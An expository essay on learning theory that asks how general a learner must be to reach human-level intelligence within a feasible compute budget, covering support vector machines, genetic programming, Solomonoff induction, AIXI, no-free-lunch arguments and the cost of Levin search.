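# How general a learner must be to reach human-level intelligence at feasible computational cost

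## The question and the learners it compares

In machine learning, a learner is a procedure that turns data or experience into predictions or actions. Learners differ in generality, meaning how many kinds of task they can learn. A spam filter learns only to sort mail, while a child learns to talk, tie shoelaces and do algebra. Mathematicians have described ideal learners that can learn any pattern a computer program could produce, but nobody can build one because they need unlimited computation. Each method that engineers use in practice can learn only a small share of those patterns. A learner that matches an educated human adult must fall somewhere between these methods and the ideal. How close to the ideal it must be, and whether anyone could pay for the computation, are open questions.

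The comparison uses four learners as reference points: two practical methods, support vector machines and genetic programming, and two that exist only as mathematics, Solomonoff induction and AIXI.

### Support vector machines and genetic programming

A support vector machine learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into two classes. Cortes and Vapnik (1995) gave the method its familiar form in *Support-Vector Networks* and tested it on recognition of written characters. Each input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a scanned digit, and can be treated as a point in space. The method maps each point into a space with far more dimensions, using a mapping the engineer chooses in advance, and searches there for a flat boundary with one class on either side. If many boundaries do this, the method chooses the one with the widest margin, the gap between the two classes.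 Only the examples at the edge of the gap, called support vectors, determine the boundary, so any other example could move a little without changing it.

The second space can be enormous. For inputs of 200 numbers, Cortes and Vapnik reckon that a boundary described by a polynomial of degree 4 or 5 may call for a billion dimensions. The machine avoids working there by means of a kernel, a function $K(u,v)$ that takes two raw inputs and directly returns the one quantity the method needs from the larger space, the dot product of their images. With a suitable kernel this amounts to a measure of similarity. The finished classifier is

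$$f(x)=\operatorname{sign}\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i\,y_i\,K(x_i,x)+b\Big)$$

where the $x_i$ are the support vectors, $y_i$ is the label of each (+1 or −1), and training supplies the weights $\alpha_i$ and the offset $b$. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, $K(u,v)=\exp(-\lVert u-v\rVert^2/\sigma^2)$, which equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 once they lie further apart than the width $\sigma$. A new input then gets its class by a weighted vote of the stored examples near it.

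Real data seldom separate cleanly. Finding the boundary with the fewest errors is NP-complete, and so impractical for large problems. Cortes and Vapnik instead minimise the total amount by which examples cross the boundary, a problem with a unique solution that efficient algorithms can find. For data that do separate, they cite a guarantee that the expected error rate on new examples is at most the expected number of support vectors divided by the number of training examples, however many dimensions the second space has. In their experiments this ratio was sometimes as low as 0.03.

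Training adjusts the weights and the offset but not the kernel, so the engineer's choice of kernel determines which inputs the machine treats as similar. The machine therefore favors some hypotheses over others before it receives any data. Such preferences are called the learner's inductive bias.

Genetic programming assumes less about the solution and searches for a whole program, using a procedure borrowed from evolution. In a survey chapter, Langdon and colleagues (2008) explain that candidate programs are usually written as syntax trees. The program max(x\*x, x+3\*y) has "max" at the root, branches for x\*x and x+3\*y, and variables and constants at the tips. To find a formula that fits a table of measurements, the computer generates a population of random trees, runs each on the table and gives it a fitness score for how closely its outputs match. Trees with better scores are more likely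 to become parents.

*A Genetic Programming Tutorial* lists the operations that produce the next generation. The main ones are crossover, mutation and reproduction. Crossover swaps branches between parents. For example, replacing x\*x in max(x\*x, x+3\*y) with the branch y−2 from another tree gives the child max(y−2, x+3\*y). Mutation replaces a piece of a program with a random new one, so the 3 might become a 7. Reproduction copies a program unchanged. The cycle repeats until some program is good enough or the budget runs out. The tutorial calls the method domain-independent, which is true of the procedure, but the engineer still has to supply the building blocks and a fitness score for each new problem.

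### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

Both ideal learners rest on a measure of simplicity, Kolmogorov complexity. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, defines it for a string of bits $x$ as

$$K(x)=\min_p\{\ell(p):U(p)=x\}$$

$U$ is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, $p$ is a binary program, and $\ell(p)$ is its length in bits. So $K(x)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, give the example of a string of a trillion zeros, which a short loop can print. A typical random string of the same length has no description much shorter than itself. Changing $U$ shifts $K$ by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates from one machine to the other. No algorithm computes $K$ for every string. We can keep finding shorter programs, but in general we can't be sure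 we have found the shortest.

Ray Solomonoff turned this idea into a method of prediction in the 1960s. An old item from intelligence tests, which Legg and Hutter discuss, shows the principle. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, almost everyone answers 10. Yet the polynomial $2k^4-20k^3+70k^2-98k+48$ also yields 2, 4, 6 and 8 for $k$ from 1 to 4, and its next value is 58. People prefer 10 because the rule behind it is simpler. Solomonoff induction applies the same preference to every possible program at once. It gives a string $x$ the probability

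$$\xi(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where the sum runs over all programs whose output begins with $x$. The weight $2^{-\ell(p)}$ is the chance of producing $p$ by flipping a coin for each bit, so one extra bit of length halves a program's say. To predict the next bit, the method divides the probability of the longer string by that of the string seen so far. Programs that contradict the data drop out of the sum, and among the survivors the short ones dominate.

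Solomonoff proved that this works whenever some computable probability distribution $\mu$ generates the data. The expected squared gap between predicted and true probability, summed over all time, stays below $\tfrac12\ln 2\cdot K(\mu)$ plus a constant. For a source that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the bound is about 347 plus the constant. Because the sum is finite, the gap must shrink to zero. A universal learner is one that has a performance guarantee of this kind for every computable environment.

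Solomonoff's predictor watches and does not act. Legg (2008), in *Machine Super Intelligence*, illustrates the difference with the planets, whose paths do not depend on anyone's forecast, and with chess, where a player's own moves shape what comes next. Marcus Hutter extended the theory to the second sort of case. His agent, AIXI, interacts with its environment in cycles. In cycle $k$ it takes an action $a_k$ and receives an observation $o_k$ and a numerical reward $r_k$, and it chooses the action by this rule:

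$$a_k:=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_kr_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_mr_m}(r_k+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)=o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right.

- $q$ is a program that might be the environment. Fed the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, it prints observations and rewards.
- The last sum adds up $2^{-\ell(q)}$ over every program that reproduces the agent's actual history and one particular imagined future. Apart from a scaling factor, this is Solomonoff's probability for that future.
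- $(r_k+\cdots+r_m)$ is the total reward in that future, from the present cycle to the last one, $m$.
- Each $\sum_{o\,r}$ takes in all the observations and rewards with which the environment might reply, and each $\max$ picks the best action given the replies up to then. They alternate because agent and environment take turns.
- $\arg\max$ at the front returns the action itself rather than its value.

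Hutter presented "strong arguments" that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. Later results, summarised in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015), weaken that claim. AIXI learns to predict the rewards of the actions it takes, but in general not of those it never tries, and in some computable environments its behaviour does not approach the best possible even in the long run. Nor can anyone run AIXI, since, as Legg notes, the theory assumes infinite computational resources.

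### What "general" can mean

One of these learners can be more general than another in at least three senses. A learner's range of representation is the set of functions or programs it can express. Its range of learning is the set of tasks it can master with feasible amounts of data and computation. A trained system's range of competence is the set of tasks it already does well.

The worked examples that follow set the feasible budget at $10^{27}$ operations, a round number for the order of magnitude of a large present-day training run. Developers rarely publish exact counts, so the last digit of the exponent is uncertain. A hundred thousand processors, each running continuously at $10^{15}$ operations a second, would take nearly four months to perform that many operations. In powers of two, the budget is about $2^{90}$. A search that spent one operation on each candidate program would use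 most of this budget to try every string of 89 bits, the length of roughly eleven characters of ordinary text.

| Learner | Can express | Can learn with unlimited data and computation | Can learn within $10^{27}$ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, Gaussian kernel | Any continuous function on a bounded region, as closely as desired | The same functions | Functions that change slowly between neighbouring examples |
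| Genetic programming, Turing-complete language | Any program | Any program that its fitness score can single out | Mostly short programs that the search can reach by small improvements |
| Solomonoff induction | Any computable distribution over sequences | All of them | Nothing, as defined |
| AIXI | Any computable environment | To predict the results of its own actions in all of them | Nothing, as defined |

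The order in the second and third columns is nearly reversed in the fourth. Cortes and Vapnik call their machine "as powerful and universal as neural networks", which is fair as a statement about representation. With enough support vectors and a suitable width, sums of Gaussian bumps can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region. But each bump covers only its own neighbourhood, so the learner needs examples from every region where the function behaves differently. If each input consists of 27 numbers and the range of each number is divided into ten, there are $10^{27}$ cells, and one operation per cell exhausts the budget. Images of written characters have many more than 27 pixels, but the method copes with them, presumably because actual handwriting fills a tiny part of the space and similar-looking images usually show the same character. The Gaussian kernel is a poor bias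 for functions such as parity (whether a string holds an odd number of ones), where similar inputs often have different outputs.

Genetic programming is limited instead by its search. Once its building blocks include memory and loops, its language is Turing-complete, so it can express any program a computer can run, including AIXI's candidate environments. But each extra bit of length doubles the number of possible programs, and selection helps only if a partly correct program scores better than a useless one. Many formulas meet this condition, but a sorting routine or a parser often does not, because one wrong instruction may make it fail every test. An engineer can sometimes fix this with a better fitness score or better building blocks, but the engineer has then done part of the learning.

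Range of competence can differ from both of the others. A trained support vector machine does the one task in its training set. A large language model, a neural network that has learned to continue text, may do thousands of tasks after a single course of training. It may also show in-context learning, which means adapting to a new task from the input alone, with the network's weights unchanged. For example, a user might type in the rules of an invented card game with two or three sample hands, and the model would then play. Here both the training procedure that set the weights and the trained network that picks up the game are learners to assess, and their ranges of learning may differ.

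### Two scales of generality

Legg and Hutter proposed a single number for the generality of any agent $\pi$, which they call its universal intelligence:

$$\Upsilon(\pi):=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

$E$ is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected total reward in environment $\mu$. The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ gives simpler environments more weight, as Solomonoff's prior does. AIXI has the highest possible score by construction.

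Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, below a very simple agent on their scale. Deep Blue earns a lot of reward at chess, but chess is only one environment with a small weight, and Deep Blue earns almost nothing in the others. The simple agent keeps a table of which action brought the most reward after each observation, follows the table nine times in ten and otherwise acts at random. It misses some easy patterns. If an environment rewards alternating between "up" and "down", for example, the agent needs to remember its own last move, so a version with a longer memory scores higher. Legg and Hutter give no score for humans, but they allow that it might not be high compared with that of some machine learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for the human senses.

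*Universal Intelligence* defines $\Upsilon$ through $K$, so nobody can compute it exactly. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) adds that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet environments of 100 bits or fewer almost completely determine an agent's score. A hundred bits is about a dozen characters of text. Tasks like learning a trade or a foreign language presumably take more than that to specify, so the tasks people care about would barely affect the score.

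Leike and Hutter found a deeper problem in the choice of the machine $U$. Changing the machine adds at most a constant number of errors to Solomonoff's predictor, but an agent that acts has no similar guarantee. They construct a machine that gives high prior probability to a trap: an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows some fixed policy, but gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it. AIXI built on this machine follows the policy as long as it expects more than a very small reward from doing so, and therefore never learns that the trap doesn't exist. Its score on another machine can be arbitrarily close to the minimum, while any computable policy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum on a suitably chosen machine. These machines are contrived, and a natural choice of $U$ might rule them out, but nobody has yet defined what makes a machine natural.

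The formula also has no term for computation, so it can't show whether a given level of generality is computationally feasible. A lookup table bigger than the Earth gets the same score as a compact program with the same behaviour.

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) gives a qualitative scale of generalisation, ordered by how far a new situation can differ from earlier ones before the system fails. The lowest level is no generalisation, as in a program that plays noughts and crosses by exhaustive search and so faces no uncertainty. Local generalisation means handling new examples of a known task, such as telling cats from dogs in new photographs after training on many labelled ones. Broad generalisation covers a whole family of tasks, including situations the designers did not foresee. Chollet's example is a household robot that can make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen.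 Extreme generalisation is the ability to handle entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. In 2019, his only examples of it were humans and possibly some other species. The highest level is universality, which would extend to any task that could practically arise in the universe. That is still narrower than the set of all conceivable tasks, which is the setting of the no-free-lunch theorem. The theorem states that no learner beats chance on unseen inputs when its performance is averaged over all possible functions.

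Support vector machines are at the local level. Chollet also placed the deep neural networks of 2019 there, before today's leading systems existed. AIXI would be at the universal level if anyone could run it.

Chollet also warns that skill at a task shows little about generality, because a developer can produce skill by building in the answer or by supplying unlimited training data. Given a dense enough sample of situations, a table that matches each new input to the nearest stored one could master any video game, but it would be no better at the next game. A wide range of competence is therefore weak evidence of a wide range of learning. Chollet wants tests to use tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen, and to account for what the system started with and how much experience it had.

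Chollet also disagrees with Legg and Hutter about the standard of comparison. Legg and Hutter wanted a measure with no reference to people. Chollet thinks an absolute standard is a mistake because intelligence always has a scope, and that the range of human tasks is the only scope anyone can measure against at present. His case depends partly on the disputed view that human minds are themselves specialised.

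"Human-level" is also defined here by comparison with people. It means matching an educated adult both in the range of cognitive tasks done and in how efficiently new ones are learned. The first condition excludes Deep Blue, which could only play chess. The second excludes a system that can do many tasks but needs a million worked examples to learn each new one. The comparison is with one person, not with humanity's pooled knowledge, and it leaves out strength and dexterity. It also doesn't limit what a machine may have built in from the start. Humans are born with assumptions about objects, space and other people, and a machine given equivalent assumptions still qualifies if it can then learn what an adult can learn from a comparable amount of experience.

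## Mathematical limits on learning without assumptions

For finite sets of inputs and outputs, the proof of the no-free-lunch theorem needs only counting. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the proof in a few lines.

Suppose there are $n$ inputs and $k$ possible outputs, and the learner has seen the correct outputs for $m$ of the inputs. At each of the other $n-m$ inputs the function could take any of $k$ values, so $k^{\,n-m}$ functions fit the data. If we fix the value at one unseen input, $n-m-1$ inputs are still free, so $k^{\,n-m-1}$ functions remain, whichever value we chose. Every answer at that input is therefore equally common among the functions that fit the data, and any method of guessing is right for exactly one in $k$ of them.

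In one example, a function has 19 possible inputs and 19 possible outputs, both numbered from 0 to 18. The learner observes $f(4)=4$, $f(8)=8$ and $f(11)=11$ and has to predict $f(0)$. About 288 quintillion functions ($19^{16}$) fit these observations. For each possible value of $f(0)$, about 15 quintillion of them ($19^{15}$) give that value.

Most people would guess $f(x)=x$ and answer 0. But the cubic $x^3-4x^2-6x+9$, taken as a remainder after division by 19, passes through the same three points and gives 9. Statisticians usually advise choosing from a small class of functions, because a large class will contain some that fit the sample by chance. There are only 361 straight lines here, compared with 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less. But the class of functions $x^3-4x^2+ax+b$, which includes the cubic above, also has 361 members. Following the advice therefore still leaves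 open which small class to choose. Preferring low-degree polynomials isn't a safe general rule either, because they fit some easily described functions badly, such as the one that equals 0 for inputs below 10 and 10 for the rest.

Giving all $19^{19}$ functions equal probability at the start doesn't help a Bayesian statistician, who assigns a probability to every hypothesis and revises it as data arrive. After three observations, the functions that fit the data are still equally probable, and the chance that $f(0)=0$ is still 1 in 19. Guessing and testing does no better. If the statistician picks randomly among the functions that fit until one passes a test on held-back inputs, that function's values on inputs neither observed nor tested are still random.

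The theorem weights all functions equally, but we need not assume that the world does. Functions with short descriptions are extremely rare. In the example, listing the values of an arbitrary function takes about 81 bits, and at most one function in 900 billion has a description of 40 bits or fewer. A learner that prefers short descriptions relies on its tasks coming mostly from this minority. The exact form of the theorem also depends on what counts as success, and Sterkenburg (2026) notes in *Solomonoff induction* that sufficiently weak standards do allow a free lunch.

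### Learning the bias from past tasks

One reply is that learners don't start from nothing. Engineers keep the methods that worked on earlier problems, and evolution shaped the brain over billions of years, so experience may be able to supply the bias.

Ebtekar and colleagues show by the same counting argument that earlier problems cannot be the first source of a learner's bias. Suppose a learner faces $N$ problems in turn, each with its own function, and learns the first $m$ functions completely. If we number the $k^n$ possible functions, the whole run becomes a single function from each problem's position to its function's number, so the earlier proof applies unchanged. Of the $k^{(N-m)n}$ runs that begin as observed, exactly $k^{(N-m-1)n}$ have any given function next.

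The 19-point world has about $2\times10^{24}$ functions. A learner might solve a million problems there and find a straight line every time. Among all possible sequences of problems that begin this way, straight lines come next no more often than their share of the $2\times10^{24}$ functions. The learner can treat its record as evidence for another straight line only if it already expects new problems to resemble old ones.

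The same limit applies to evolution. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine an infinite population of creatures, each wired to compute one function on the 19 points. Each day the creatures receive one input $x$, and a creature survives only if its function returns $x$. After days with inputs 4, 8 and 11, the survivors are the creatures whose functions fit all three observations. If the original population contained all functions in equal numbers, only 1 in 19 survivors will get through a fourth day with a new input, the same fraction as if there had been no selection.

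Real evolution presumably had a better start, because molecules can arrange themselves into simple computing devices. Functions that small circuits compute would therefore have been over-represented from the beginning. On this account, the first bias came from physics, and later learning could build on it.

### Solomonoff's error bound

Solomonoff induction is explicitly biased towards short programs, and a simple argument using log loss shows what the learner gains from this bias. A predictor that gave probability $P$ to the bit that actually came next has a log loss of $\log_2(1/P)$ bits, which is 1 if $P = 1/2$ and 0 if $P = 1$. The losses of a predictor $\nu$ over a whole sequence $x$ add up to $L(\nu,x)=\log_2(1/\nu(x))$, where $\nu(x)$ is the probability that $\nu$ gave to the sequence. A predictor's regret relative to another is its loss minus the other's loss on the same data.

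Let $\xi$ be a mixture of predictors in which $\nu_i$ has weight $w_i$. The sum $\xi(x)$ contains the term $w_i\,\nu_i(x)$ and can't be smaller than it, so

$$L(\xi,x)-L(\nu_i,x)=\log_2\frac{\nu_i(x)}{\xi(x)}\le\log_2\frac{1}{w_i}.$$

In Solomonoff's mixture, a predictor whose shortest program has $K$ bits has a weight of about $2^{-K}$. The mixture's regret against that predictor is therefore at most $K$ bits plus a constant, for every sequence, even one that an adversary picks.

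If a program of $K$ bits generates the sequence without any randomness, that program predicts it with zero loss, so Solomonoff's predictor has a total loss of at most $K$ bits. Each wrong guess adds at least one bit of loss, because the predictor must have given the true outcome a probability of one half or less. The predictor therefore makes at most about $K$ wrong guesses, however long the sequence is. For sources with some randomness, Ebtekar and colleagues prove that the predictor's expected loss exceeds that of the best possible predictor by at most the complexity of the source, again plus a constant.

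A learner makes at most about 1,000 mistakes on a pattern that takes 1,000 bits to specify. The bound doesn't limit when those mistakes occur. Hutter's *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) points out that predictions can still be poor at occasional late times, specifically those with a simple description. The bound is also of little use until the data are longer than the pattern's description. If the pattern takes a billion bits to describe, the learner has no guarantee about its first billion predictions.

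All this assumes that the source is computable. Nobody has shown that nature is computable, so Sterkenburg counts this as an inductive assumption like any other, though a very weak one. Learning may still be possible without it. Hutter asked in 2009 about a sequence in which each even-numbered bit copies the bit before it and the rest follow no computable rule. A child would soon predict the copies, but Hutter didn't know whether Solomonoff's method would. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Jan Leike's doctoral thesis, a normalised version of the method does learn them.

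One can also avoid assumptions about nature altogether by making assumptions about rival prediction methods instead. Any method that people can run is presumably computable, even if nature is not. The regret bound already has this form, since it compares Solomonoff's predictor with rival methods and not with the truth. Sterkenburg compares this approach to Hans Reichenbach's defence of induction, which held that induction may fail but will succeed if any method can.

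### A bound relative to background information

The regret bound has a practical weakness. A specialist's program may contain a dictionary, a star catalogue and a century of weather records, so its length runs to billions of bits and the bound against it is useless. Ebtekar and colleagues respond by giving Solomonoff's predictor the same background. Their universal computer $U$ has a second input, $q$, which holds everything the observer has access to, such as a snapshot of the World Wide Web. The predictor becomes

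$$M^q(x)=\Pr\nolimits_{\alpha}\big(U^q(\alpha)\ \text{begins with}\ x\big),$$

where $\alpha$ is a program made of coin flips. A program that finds the star catalogue in $q$ now needs only a short pointer to it. The length of the shortest pointer measures how accessible a piece of information is. For *Hamlet*, it could be the full text, a compressed file, a download command or, for someone who knows the play, just its name.

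Let $\mu_p$ be a rival predictor with code $p$, of any length. The proof compares the two in three steps.

1. Give $p$ to Solomonoff's predictor as background. One fixed program tells the machine to run its background as code, and coin flips produce that program with a fixed probability. So $M^p(x)\ge c\,\mu_p(x)$, where the constant $c$ depends only on $U$.
2. Add $q$ to the background. Another fixed program ignores $q$, so the addition lowers the probability of $x$ by at most a constant factor.
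3. Put these together:

$$L(M^q,x)-L(\mu_p,x)=\log_2\frac{\mu_p(x)}{M^q(x)}\le\log_2\frac{M^{p,q}(x)}{M^q(x)}+\text{constant}.$$

The last logarithm is the number of bits that $p$ saves in describing the data for someone who already has $q$, which is the information about the data that the rival's code contains and the background lacks. The rival can win by at most this much, plus the constant. It will win by a lot if its code contains the results of next year's football matches. A billion random digits unrelated to the data would give it no advantage, although a bound based on program length would allow for a billion-digit one.

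A clever engineer is unlikely to write such a rival. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that a short procedure working from $q$, even with random bits, can't be expected to produce code with much extra information about the data. The expected gain is at most the length of the procedure plus a constant. They conclude that no realistic method does much better than $M^q$, on the further assumption that engineers are themselves computable processes. The guarantee is only relative to other methods, and all of them, including $M^q$, predict badly if the data have no structure that anyone could find.

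This gives a way to tell a bad learner from inadequate data. Some image classifiers separate water birds from land birds by checking for water in the background. If $M^q$ would make the same mistake from the same photographs, a better algorithm can't fix the problem, and the engineer needs to find out what else people know about birds and supply that.

The bound applies only to log loss, which lets a predictor hedge. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that it fails if the learner must commit to 0 or 1 and is scored by the number of mistakes. In that case, the learner is wrong every time on some sequence, even though one of the rules "always 0" and "always 1" is right at least half the time. This sequence is incomputable and has to be built from the learner's own predictions, so it is unlikely to occur by accident, but many real decisions do have to be all or nothing.

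### The choice of reference machine

The constants in these bounds depend on the machine $U$ and can be arbitrarily large. Leike and Hutter describe a machine with no programs of $m$ bits or fewer. Every sequence then has a complexity above $m$, so the error bound guarantees nothing about the first $m$ predictions. More generally, a suitable machine can produce almost any initial preferences among sequences of a fixed length, because a sequence counts as simple if the machine has a short program for it.

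The grue problem in philosophy, which Hutter includes in his list, raises a similar difficulty. Call something "grue" if it is green until 2020 and blue thereafter, and "bleen" if it is blue until 2020 and green thereafter. Emeralds seen before 2020 fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. The first hypothesis is simpler in English, but the second is simpler in a language whose basic words are "grue" and "bleen".

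Attempts to find a natural machine have failed so far. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how short a program each needs to simulate the others, and proved that no stable ranking of this kind exists. Accepting only machines with short translators to and from a standard machine would still require someone to choose the standard. In 2009 Hutter rated finding a natural machine the hardest of his open problems and the second most important.

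Learning the machine from data doesn't remove the choice either. In *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, Young (2026) gives every universal machine an initial weight and updates the weights on a dataset of sequences. The average excess error falls to zero as the dataset grows. But Young proves that the predictors built this way are exactly the Solomonoff predictors, so the choice of weights plays the same role as the choice of machine.

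One reply is that the choice of machine stops mattering in the long run. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* states that Solomonoff induction eventually succeeds "even for terrible choices" of machine, but this helps little when a learner has only a human lifetime's data. Another reply, from Ebtekar and colleagues, is that any better machine an observer knows of is already part of the background $q$. Using it requires only a pointer to its interpreter, so the constant can be small. I find no fault in the mathematics, but it guarantees only that the learner will keep up with rivals who share its background. If a culture's concepts were misleading, its background would be too, and the bound would still hold.

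Neither reply covers agents. A bad machine that is only slightly distorted can use the imaginary trap described earlier to hold AIXI to an arbitrary policy. If the agent obeys whenever it expects at least a thousandth of the maximum reward, the bad machine can simulate the ordinary one with ten extra bits. Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp avoids the problem by exploring more, and its average performance approaches the best possible whichever machine is used. Leike and Hutter object that BayesExp must sometimes try actions it knows are likely to be very harmful or dangerous.

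### Every computable predictor fails somewhere

No computable method has the same reach as Solomonoff's predictor, which is incomputable. Hilary Putnam showed this in 1963, in a critique of Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, and Sterkenburg gives a short proof. Given any computable predictor, we can build a sequence in which each bit is the one the predictor considers less likely, or either bit if it considers them equally likely. The predictor loses at least one bit at every step. But the sequence is computable, because this procedure is a program for generating it, and that program would predict it without loss.

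Adding the program to those the predictor considers produces a new predictor, which the same construction defeats. Solomonoff's method avoids this because it isn't computable. A computer can approximate its predictions ever more closely, but can't calculate the remaining error. Sterkenburg considers this a failure to reconcile two reasonable demands, that a universal method should detect every computable pattern and that people should be able to run it. Ebtekar and colleagues treat $M^q$ as an idealisation, useful as a standard that practical methods can approach.

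Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) measures how much the failure costs. Legg lets the predictor have unlimited time and data, and counts it as having learned a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Putnam's recipe adds only a few instructions to the predictor's own program. Every predictor $p$ therefore fails on some sequence whose complexity is at most $K(p)$ plus a constant. Now suppose that $p$ can learn all sequences of complexity up to $n$. The one that defeats it must have a complexity above $n$, and hence

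$$K(p)>n-\text{constant}.$$

A predictor that learns everything up to a million bits of complexity must itself contain roughly a million bits.

Legg also shows that predictors of about this size exist. Their design includes a stored number, $h$, which counts the programs of at most $n$ bits that go on producing output forever. To predict the next bit, the predictor runs all programs of at most $n$ bits in parallel until $h$ of them have produced enough output, then uses the next bit from one that agrees with the data. Storing $h$ takes little more than $n$ bits. But whoever builds the predictor must already have $h$, because no short program can calculate it from $n$. If one could, the whole predictor would be short, which the theorem rules out. Legg adds that Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits what mathematicians can prove about predictors beyond a moderate complexity, so we shouldn't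 expect a neat theory of the powerful ones.

This is a serious obstacle to a small program that learns every moderately simple pattern, but less of one to a human-level learner. A million bits is only 125 kilobytes, and the theorem concerns learners that must succeed on *all* sequences up to some complexity. A simple predictor can learn many sequences far more complex than itself. For instance, one that looks for repetition will learn any repeating string, however long and random the repeated part. Nobody has shown that adults can learn every pattern up to some level of complexity, and a person would probably fail to learn a sequence designed to defeat their guesses.

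### Low complexity relative to what?

Micah Goldblum and colleagues proposed a more practical way around the no-free-lunch theorem in a 2024 position paper. Ebtekar and colleagues quote them as saying that real-world datasets and machine learning models share a "low-complexity structure", which lets a single class of models generalise across many domains. If they are right, the functions that make learning hopeless in the counting argument rarely occur in practice, and a broad learner that prefers simplicity should do well.

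Ebtekar and colleagues don't dispute that the complexity is low, but they ask what it is low relative to, since complexity depends on the machine used to measure it. They also ask why we should expect it to stay low. If the reason for trusting simplicity is that it has worked so far, the no-free-lunch result for past tasks applies to that argument. They define simplicity relative to the background an observer has, and promise only that no accessible rival will do much better.

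The two sides are partly answering different questions. The objection is right that a record of success is not enough to justify induction from complete ignorance. But someone who wants to know whether a broad learner will work on medicine, law and plumbing can assume, as every other science does, that the future will resemble the past in the usual ways. The answer then depends on the claim about real data, which experiments can test.

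### How wide the bias must be

So a learner needs some bias, but that bias can favor some hypotheses without excluding any. In the 19-point example, a learner that considers only straight lines is certain after two observations, but can never learn a cubic. A learner that treats all polynomials up to degree three as equally likely needs four observations, and after seeing 4, 8 and 11 still gives $f(0)=0$ a probability of 1 in 19. A third learner, which puts half its initial probability on the lines and half on the larger class, gives $f(0)=0$ a probability of about 95% after the same three observations. If a fourth observation contradicts the line, the third learner drops the lines and settles on the right cubic as soon as the second learner would. By the mixture bound, its total log loss never exceeds that of either of the other two learners by more than one bit.

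A learner can therefore consider a huge range of hypotheses and still learn familiar things from little data, provided it gives the familiar hypotheses enough weight. The theorems so far do not cover the computation needed to search that range, and universal methods need an enormous amount of it.

The no-free-lunch theorem, Solomonoff's bound and Legg's theorem also don't determine how general a human-level learner must be. If everything an educated adult can learn belonged to some modest class of functions, a learner confined to that class could match the adult, even if it failed on all other functions. If human tasks are more varied than that, the learner must be able to learn a wider range of functions. The three results are compatible with both possibilities, so deciding between them takes evidence about which tasks people actually learn and what they know before they start.

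## The computing cost of universal learners

Solomonoff's predictor is incomputable because some programs run forever, and no general test can identify them all in advance. Several learners avoid this problem by limiting or penalizing running time, so they could run on powerful enough hardware. Their guarantees look almost as broad as Solomonoff's, but the constants in their running times are far too large for any computing budget.

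### Levin search

The simplest method runs every program up to some length for the same number of steps. At $10^6$ steps per program, $10^{27}$ operations are enough to run $10^{21}$ programs, which covers all programs of up to about 69 bits. That is under nine bytes, enough to store an eight-letter word. A thousand times as many operations would add only ten bits.

A fixed limit on running time wastes steps on programs that loop forever and misses programs that need slightly longer. In 1973 Leonid Levin devised a search that needs no such limit. *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (Filan, Hutter and Leike, 2016) describes a version that works in phases. In phase $i$, every program of length $\ell\le i$ runs for $2^{i-\ell}$ steps. In phase 3, for example, the two one-bit programs run for four steps each, the four two-bit programs for two, and the eight three-bit programs for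 one. The programs of each length run for $2^i$ steps in total, so the phase takes $i\,2^i$ steps.

A program of length $\ell$ that needs $t$ steps finishes in the first phase $i$ for which $i\ge\ell+\log_2 t$. The smallest value of $\ell+\log_2 t$ among all programs that print a string $x$ is $Kt(x)$, a version of Kolmogorov complexity that includes running time. Adding one bit to a program's length increases $\ell+\log_2 t$ by as much as doubling its running time does.

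The search therefore takes about $2^{\ell}\,t$ steps, multiplied by the overhead of the schedule. According to Filan and colleagues, the first $k$ phases take $2^{k+1}(k-1)+2$ steps. For programs that need $10^6$ steps, this gives:

| Length of the program | $2^{\ell}\,t$ | Steps with the full schedule | Budgets of $10^{27}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 bits | $1.2\times10^{24}$ | $1.9\times10^{26}$ | 0.2 |
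| 62 bits | $4.6\times10^{24}$ | $7.8\times10^{26}$ | 0.8 |
| 69 bits | $5.9\times10^{26}$ | $1.1\times10^{29}$ | 110 |
| 100 bits | $1.3\times10^{36}$ | $3.2\times10^{38}$ | 300 billion |

The schedule lowers the reach from 69 bits to 62. A better schedule might recover some of those seven bits, but each halving of the overhead recovers only one.

Textbooks call Levin search optimal up to a constant factor. The factor is $2^{\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the length in bits of a program that solves every case of the problem, so it doesn't grow as the cases get larger. For a one-kilobyte program, the factor has about 2,400 digits. The search also needs a quick way to recognise a solution, which exists for a route through a maze but not for a good essay.

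Learning an easier task first can shorten the program the learner must search for. Suppose a 100-bit program contains a 45-bit routine that also solves some easier task. The learner can find this routine first, in roughly $3.5\times10^{19}$ operations, and add it to its programming language under a five-bit name. The full program then takes only $55+5=60$ bits. This reduces Levin search from about $10^{36}$ operations to about $10^{24}$, or from $3\times10^{38}$ to $2\times10^{26}$ with the full schedule. Both reduced totals are within the budget.

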